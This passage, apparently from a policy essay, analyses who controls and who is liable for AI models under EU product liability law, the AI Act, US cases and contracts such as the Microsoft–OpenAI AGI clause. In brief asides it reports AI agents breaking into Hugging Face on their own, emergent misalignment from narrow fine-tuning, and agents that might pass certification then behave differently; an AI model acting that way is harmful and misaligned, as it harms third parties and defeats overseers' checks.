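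A manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, which matters for abilities that nobody knew about at release. If the manufacturer still controls the product, this test applies throughout the period of control as well as on the day of sale. The developer in the hospital case could perhaps use this defence for an attack in the first year, but it would be much harder to use once a researcher had publicly reported the model's hacking ability.

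A manufacturer has control here if it can supply updates, even if somebody else decides whether to install them. A developer would therefore usually still have control even when its customer runs the model. However, under the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if installation was beyond its control, for instance because the owner didn't install the update it supplied. This may not protect the developer from a claim over a defect that already existed when it delivered the model.

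An old version of a model is not defective just because a better one exists. A deployer that pins an old version is therefore not automatically at fault, though it would have a weak defense if the new version fixed a known danger.

### Modified models and open-source software

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't cover, and creates or increases a danger.

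The modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but badly for a fine-tuned model. Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code showed that narrow training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, so a company that had fine-tuned a model could hardly prove that it had left a given part of its behaviour untouched.

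Under managed fine-tuning, the developer authorises the modification and carries it out on its own servers, so the modification is within its control. The developer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from the deployer's examples, though it could try to recover the damages from the deployer. With open weights, the developer may have permitted modification in the licence without knowing who would do it. The Directive counts authorised modifications as within the manufacturer's control, but it's unclear whether a licence that lets anyone modify the model counts as authorisation.

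The Directive exempts free and open-source software if the maker develops or supplies it outside commercial activity. Supplying software free of charge can still be commercial if a company does it for business reasons. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that the exemption covers a free tool that a business offers on its own website. On that view, a university that published a model for research would probably be exempt, but Moonshot, which sells access to the models it publishes, might not be. Moonshot's restrictions on large hosts could also disqualify Kimi K3 from the exemption, as they probably do under the Cyber Resilience Act.

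If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim from that company but not from the software's maker. A hospital supplier that uses a university's model is therefore liable for faults it may be unable to find or repair.

### National versions of the Directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. When Reed Smith checked in August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress. Germany has since passed its law, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

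A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so if Austria misses the deadline, a patient there may have to rely on the old law until parliament acts. Courts should still read that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

States can also decide whether manufacturers may use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for the same undiscoverable ability in the same model. This may be one of the most important differences between national laws for AI.

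### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act has separate rules on when a company that modifies someone else's AI takes on a provider's duties. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but normally has to cooperate with the new provider.

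As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

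Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this level. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and the software company fine-tunes all of it on 10 million, the company uses less than a millionth of the original computing power. Yet Betley and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples. The Directive's test of new or increased danger is harder to apply than the computing-power test but more relevant to an injured person, because computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is.

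The AI Act doesn't itself give injured people a right to compensation, but it can help them because, under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a 16-month delay for systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists. Until the rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system, claimants can't use a breach of them to establish a defect.

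### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to De Chiara and colleagues, the directive would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. Without it, people who suffer harms such as lost money or discrimination, which the product liability rules don't cover, depend mainly on national law and usually have to prove fault.

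The European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act can punish a company that breaks its rules and still leave the person who was hurt uncompensated.

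After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a wider debate about who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a model goes on sale. The EU's product liability rules may not cover such harm, because a manufacturer isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. They also wouldn't compensate a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim.

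### American cases and bills

American courts have had to apply older liability law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. She also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component, the language model behind the app. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

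In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide claimed that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing among other things that their son had misused the service in breach of its terms. Even if a contract can't exclude a claim for injury, a developer can use it as evidence of how it expected people to use the product.

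Both cases concern conversations on a service that the defendant ran and could change, so the link between control and harm is fairly direct. A court would face harder questions if the user had been talking to a retrained copy of an open-weight model on a third party's server.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger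 state laws.

The phrase "unintended actions" would fit an agent that broke into a network on its own, but it fits less well when criminals tell a model to attack a hospital and it does so. The final wording might settle whether the law covers both cases. If it covered only models acting on their own, a developer would have a stronger reason to prevent that than to keep its models from helping attackers.

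### Where control and liability part

The table compares practical control with likely liability under the new EU rules, assuming the product or model is defective and the company supplied it commercially.

| Form of release | Who can prevent harm after release | Who is liable to an injured person | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Developer for the model and filters; deployer for its prompts and tools | Deployer for its product; developer for a defective model | The deployer may pay for a fault it can't repair |
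| Managed fine-tuning | Developer for the base, training method and filters; deployer for its examples | Deployer for its product; developer for a defective model, including changes it authorised | Either may pay for the other's mistake |
| Customer-run model | Deployer | Deployer for its product; developer for defects present at delivery and for missing updates it could have supplied | The developer may pay although it can't install a fix |
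| Open weights | Each holder, for its own copy | Companies that build products on the model; the developer, unless the open-source exemption applies | The developer can't stop the harm, and holders who misuse the model may be impossible to find |

The law isn't always wrong to make a deployer pay for the developer's faults, because this gives the deployer a reason to choose a careful developer and demand an indemnity. The deployer can do this more effectively if it can compare developers' safety work and has enough bargaining power to change their terms. A small software company often has neither the ability to compare nor the bargaining power.

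Tying liability more closely to control would remove some of these mismatches, but it could reward developers for giving up control. Qiu and colleagues include a similar incentive in their analysis of openness. They assume that a developer pays a regulatory cost only if its model is less open than a legal threshold, so a developer may open its model just far enough to avoid the cost.

In an invented example, a developer would earn 40 by offering a model through an API and 25 by publishing its weights. The expected harm to outsiders is 20 with the API, because the developer can block misuse, and 60 with open weights. If the developer is liable only for harm it could still prevent after release, it pays for the 20 with the API but nothing with open weights. It would keep 20 with the API and 25 by publishing, so it publishes, and expected harm rises by 40. If it also had to pay for just 10%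 of the harm from open copies, publishing would leave it with 19, and it would choose the API.

The incentive is weaker for a model that earns much more through an API. If the API brought in 100 instead of 40, avoiding a liability of 20 would not be worth the lost revenue. The objection therefore applies most strongly to models that are dangerous but not very profitable, including those from developers trying to catch up with the leaders.

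Making developers pay for all the harm from open copies could discourage useful releases. Suppose publishing a model's weights caused no more harm than offering it through an API, but gave other people benefits worth 50, such as cheaper hosting and independent research. Under full liability, the developer would keep 20 from the API and 5 from publishing, so it would not publish, even though publishing would be better overall. Exempting such a model from liability could be worthwhile, but a blanket exemption would also cover dangerous models.

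A better rule would count the decision to publish as an exercise of control. The developer chose the training data, the tests and the time of release, and it could have offered the model through an API for longer. The Directive already partly does this, because giving up control doesn't end a commercial developer's liability for defects that were present at release. A court could ask whether Moonshot had tested Kimi K3 well enough before publishing the weights, without expecting the company to block a copy on someone else's computer.

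## Contracts that share control or shift it

In the hospital case, whichever company controls the model controls it all the time. A contract could instead let the software company control its version normally, and transfer control to the developer once someone shows that the model can break into networks. The companies could also make every decision jointly, but giving each a veto can weaken one side's incentive to invest without strengthening the other's. The Department of War also objected to anything that looked like giving a supplier the power of approval.

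### Control that depends on events

Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton studied shifting control in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, as Hart describes it, a manager needs an investor's money. The investor cares about profit, while the manager also gets private benefits from running the company, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision. If the manager has control, she may protect those benefits at the expense of profit, and an investor who expects this may refuse to invest. If the investor has control, he may pursue profit even when this destroys private benefits worth more than he gains, because the manager has no money to pay him to stop.

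In an example with invented figures, the company needs 85 from an investor who will receive all the profit, and good and bad times are equally likely.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the company carries on | 100 | 20 |
| Profit if the investor sells it | 110 | 70 |
| Manager's private benefit if it carries on | 30 | 30 |

The company should carry on in good times, when that yields 130 against 110 for closing, and close in bad times, when closing yields 70 against 50 for carrying on. An investor with full control always closes it, which wastes 20 in good times. A manager with full control refuses to close it in bad times unless the investor pays her at least 30. The investor then receives at most 70 on average, so he doesn't invest. If the manager has control in good times and the investor has control in bad times, each makes the right choice, and the investor receives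 85 on average, which is just enough for him to invest.

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found contracts like this in venture capital deals for technology start-ups. A venture capitalist might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and give up most control rights if the company did very well. The company's results could shift control even if it had not missed a payment. An accountant can check earnings, but contracts over AI models need triggers for events that are much harder to measure.

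### A safety trigger for a pinned version

Suppose each deployer may pin its model version until a defined safety trigger occurs, after which the developer may force a change. In the earlier examples, a safety fix was worth 50 overall, while a cost-cutting change that burdened deployers lost 40. With thousands of deployers and no side payments, a developer in full control makes both changes, for a net gain of 10. Deployers in full control refuse both, for a net gain of zero. A perfect trigger would allow only the fix, for a gain of 50. A trigger that allowed 90% of such fixes and 20% of such cost-cutting changes would bring an average gain of 37.

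The companies could choose among several triggers.

| Trigger | Who verifies it | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The pinned version passes a set score on a named hacking test | A laboratory that both companies accept | The developer keeps trying new prompts and tools until the version passes; the deployer insists on an outdated test |
| Somebody uses the version in a real attack | An outside investigator | The deployer withholds its logs; the developer blames the model for an attack that needed no AI |
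| A public authority calls for a change | The authority | Either company lobbies the authority |
| The developer declares a danger | The developer, subject to later review | The developer describes a cheaper version as safer |

If control shifts only after a real attack, the evidence is strong but the shift comes too late for the victims. The developer's own declaration is the fastest trigger, so a contract might let the developer act at once and have an outside reviewer check its reasons within two weeks. If the reviewer rejected them, the developer would have to restore the old version and compensate the deployers.

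In the cost-cutting example, the developer saved 20 and the deployers lost 60. If the reviewer caught half of such changes, the developer would expect to pay 30 in compensation, more than it saved, so it would not make them. A genuine fix costs deployers 30 to install. If the reviewer wrongly rejected one genuine fix in ten, the expected compensation would be 3, less than the 20 the developer gains from the fix. These sums depend on a reviewer who can tell cost-cutting from genuine fixes. The contract would still have to limit the developer to a change no larger than the danger requires. In the hospital case, that might mean adding a filter while leaving the pinned weights in place.

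### Weights in escrow

A contract can also shift control towards the deployer. Under an escrow clause, a neutral agent keeps a copy of the weights and releases it to the deployer if the developer stops the service. Software buyers have long used the same arrangement for source code.

The agent can verify an outage by sending requests to the service, and a bankruptcy by reading court records. But a developer could avoid releasing the weights by keeping the service running too slowly to be useful, or by raising the price until the deployer left. A deployer could also try to get the weights by not paying its bills and then complaining that the developer had cut it off. The clause would therefore need a minimum speed, a maximum price and a condition that the deployer had paid.

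The agent also has to check what it is storing. Weights are of little use without the filters, any fine-tuned parts and the software needed to run the model, so the agent should run the deposited copy and compare its answers with those of the live service. Each new version needs a new deposit. A deployer without the hardware or staff to run the model would gain little unless it could hire another company to host it.

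The choice of trigger affects how much each company invests. In the earlier example of developer control, the deployer did 3 units of work. If the developer also had a 10% chance of going out of business, which would make that work worthless, the deployer would do 2.7 units. An escrow that preserved 60% of the work's value after a failure would raise this to 3.06. The escrow would not change the developer's incentives, because a failed developer earns nothing with or without it.

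An escrow that released the weights whenever talks broke down would do more harm. Suppose the deployer could then keep 60% of the value of its own work and 80% of the value of the developer's. Even if the developer still kept 60% of the value of its own work, the developer would do 4 units of work instead of 8, and total surplus would fall from 61.5 to 49.28. A narrow trigger protects the deployer against losing its supplier without making it easy for the deployer to leave with the supplier's work.

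Escrow can also defeat a recall. When Fable 5 was interrupted in June 2026, a clause releasing the weights after ten days without service would have given customers permanent copies of a model that the government was trying to restrict. An exception for safety withdrawals would prevent this, but a developer could then call a commercial decision a safety measure, so someone outside the company would have to check the reason for each withdrawal. Escrow is easier to justify for an old model whose abilities are already common than for a developer's latest model.

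### How Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried for almost seven years to make a contract depend on an event that nobody could measure, the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

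The clause resembled a venture capital contract in which the investor gives up rights if the company does extremely well. The clause could also protect something like a private benefit, since OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity. But venture capitalists use earnings as the trigger, whereas the 2019 contract used "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That wording became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. A court would have to decide which work counts, how to value it and how well a system must do it.

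Until October 2025, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). This gave the decision to the side that would gain from an early declaration. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, quoted by Willison, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the test concerned the ability to generate profit, so the companies could still have disagreed over a forecast.

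Microsoft and OpenAI signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement on 28 October. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusive rights and its payments from OpenAI's revenue would continue until AGI.

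The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but OpenAI still chose when to make a declaration for the panel to verify. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The Decoder also reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. If OpenAI's payments came to a hypothetical $5 billion a year, having the panel confirm AGI three years earlier would save it $15 billion.

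Another term let OpenAI shorten Microsoft's rights to a powerful model by keeping it inside the company, though OpenAI would give up the revenue from selling it. Microsoft could use OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models, only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use.

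The October agreement also loosened other controls. OpenAI could release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Computing power is much easier to verify than AGI, though it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

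The next dispute concerned Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI under a partnership that OpenAI announced in February 2026. In a joint statement with Microsoft that month, OpenAI (2026) said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, and that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, remained the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones. That left room for argument about whether Azure's exclusivity covered AI agents that do remember. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon led OpenAI and Microsoft to renegotiate.

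Microsoft (2026) announced the result on 27 April. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft read that phrase as the end of the AGI condition. No later revision was public by November 2026.

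| Agreement | What AGI would have changed | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | Microsoft's commercial rights would end | OpenAI's board |
| October 2025 | Exclusivity, payments to Microsoft and its research rights would end; its rights to models would continue through 2032 | OpenAI made the declaration and an expert panel verified it |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | Nobody needs to decide |

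In the April deal, Microsoft gave up exclusivity and OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its payments early. Fixed dates are hard to manipulate, but they don't change with circumstances, so Microsoft will have a licence through 2032 however capable OpenAI's models become, although OpenAI originally meant to license only technology that fell short of AGI. The April announcement does not mention the safety guardrails or the research rights from October, so the companies may still disagree about both.

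The vague clause may have been useful as a threat. Microsoft could not be sure of keeping its rights, and OpenAI could not be sure that a declaration would survive a lawsuit, so each had a reason to settle. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after the October deal, so it shared in OpenAI's gains. A small deployer would have neither a stake in the developer nor the money for a long dispute, so it would need a much clearer trigger.

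### Certified agents in a user's account

Zhang and Xu propose a trigger that a party can meet through its own conduct. Their agents could do only what the user may already do by hand, and the user could withdraw permission at any time. To control by the platform or by the user, they add a third regime, certified delegation:

| Regime | Who can exclude an agent | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
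| Platform control | The platform, for any reason | The platform can protect its systems, but users and agent makers invest too little because it may shut them out later |
| User control | The user | Investment recovers, but agent makers do too little about risks that fall on the platform and other people |
| Certified delegation | The platform, but only if the agent fails set requirements | Qualified agents have secure access, and the platform can still block unsafe ones |

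To qualify, an agent must meet requirements that an outsider can verify, such as keeping records for audit, respecting limits on how often it sends requests and collecting no more data than it needs. Certification screens for safety, and it also lets an agent's maker invest in a platform knowing that the platform cannot later exclude the agent merely for being a machine.

The best regime depends on the platform. A shopping agent that compares prices mostly helps its user, though it may disrupt advertising and fraud detection. Zhang and Xu's example is the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The case for platform control is stronger when an agent reads a user's messages, because it also handles information from friends who never agreed to this, as in the dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao.

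Certified delegation loses the least value in the simulations, which are only illustrative. The results also depend on the certifier. An agent could behave well during certification and behave differently after its next update, and a platform that helped write the requirements could make them too expensive for small rivals to meet.

The proposal concerns accounts rather than model weights. A platform can block an agent's next request if the agent loses its certificate, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of a model, so the closest match among AI models is API access. If a certification regime covered Mythos, an outsider would set the requirements for access, and Anthropic could not refuse a security firm that met them. The firm could then build a product around Mythos with less risk, but Anthropic could no longer turn away a customer it distrusted for reasons it couldn't prove.

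### Contracts as reference points

All these clauses leave something to interpretation, and the losing side may resent the result. In Hart and Moore's theory of shading (*Contracts as Reference Points*, 2008), a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and a party that feels it got less than that withholds help the contract doesn't require. A court can enforce the letter of the contract, but not extra help such as prompt work on a problem the contract never mentioned.

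This gives another reason to fix some terms and let one side decide the others. Hart and Moore use it to explain why an employment contract fixes the wage and lets the employer choose the tasks. A contract over a model could likewise fix the price and let the developer choose the version. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer gains 20 from its preferred version, the deployer loses 4, and each unit of grievance causes a loss of half a unit. If the developer chooses, the deployer's resentment causes a loss of 2. If the deployer chooses the other version, the developer's resentment causes a loss of 10. The side that cares more about the decision should therefore make it, and for a change that would ruin the hospital summaries, that might be the deployer.

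Laboratory experiments support the theory under certain conditions. In the experiment by Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, competition had set the fixed prices that sellers seldom resented. *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (2009), by the same three economists, found that contracts stopped working as reference points when their terms did not come from a competitive process. People seem to accept a price more readily when they see that the market set it.

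In a later experiment, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), the same economists found that the basic effect persisted when the parties could make informal promises and renegotiate. However, having these options changed how people judged the outcome, even when they didn't use them. In *Let's Talk* (2016), Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman found that communication had a stronger effect. Without it, rigid contracts were more common and earned both sides more. When buyers and sellers could communicate, they chose flexible contracts much more often, and both earned considerably more from them.

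### Guiding principles and posted terms

In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, Hart and the lawyer David Frydlinger propose that the parties add guiding principles to an ordinary contract and use them to settle whatever it leaves open. The principles include loyalty, which means giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own, and equity, which means dividing gains and burdens fairly. Discussing and agreeing on them early should bring the two sides' expectations closer together, so that a flexible contract causes less resentment.

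In the hospital case, honesty would require the developer to share what it knew about the hacking ability, and the software company to share its logs. Loyalty would rule out a block that saved the developer a little work but ruined the summaries. Equity might require the two companies to share the cost of retesting the summaries. The principles wouldn't determine how many spoiled summaries would make the block unjustified, but they would exclude some selfish answers and give the companies a basis for discussing the rest.

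Frydlinger, Hart and Kate Vitasek describe a real case in *A New Approach to Contracts* (2019). Dell and the delivery company FedEx rewrote their contract for handling returned computers around shared goals and principles, and costs fell by 42% within two years. But nobody compared them with a similar pair of companies that kept an ordinary contract, and companies willing to try the method may already have been willing to cooperate. The laboratory results on communication are better evidence of cause and effect, though the stakes were much smaller.

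Mass-market AI terms lack most of the conditions that make this approach work. When a developer posts its terms, the two sides never discuss what would be fair. Competition may help customers accept the initial terms, but not later changes. A small customer could seldom afford to enforce a promise of loyalty, and a developer might struggle to be loyal to thousands of customers who want different things.

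The theory also fits consumers poorly. When ChatGPT subscribers protested the loss of GPT-4o, their sense of what they were owed evidently came more from using the model every day than from terms that few of them would have read. A small customer also has little to withhold from a developer except its subscription, feedback and fault reports.

For posted terms, narrow promises are likely to work better than broad principles. A promise of six months' notice before a developer retires a version is easy to understand and check, and it requires no discussion between the parties. Guiding principles suit a few large relationships, such as a developer's contract with a government department or a major cloud company. A trade association could extend them to smaller deployers by negotiating one set of principles, and agreeing on one outside reviewer for safety changes, on behalf of hundreds of software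 companies.
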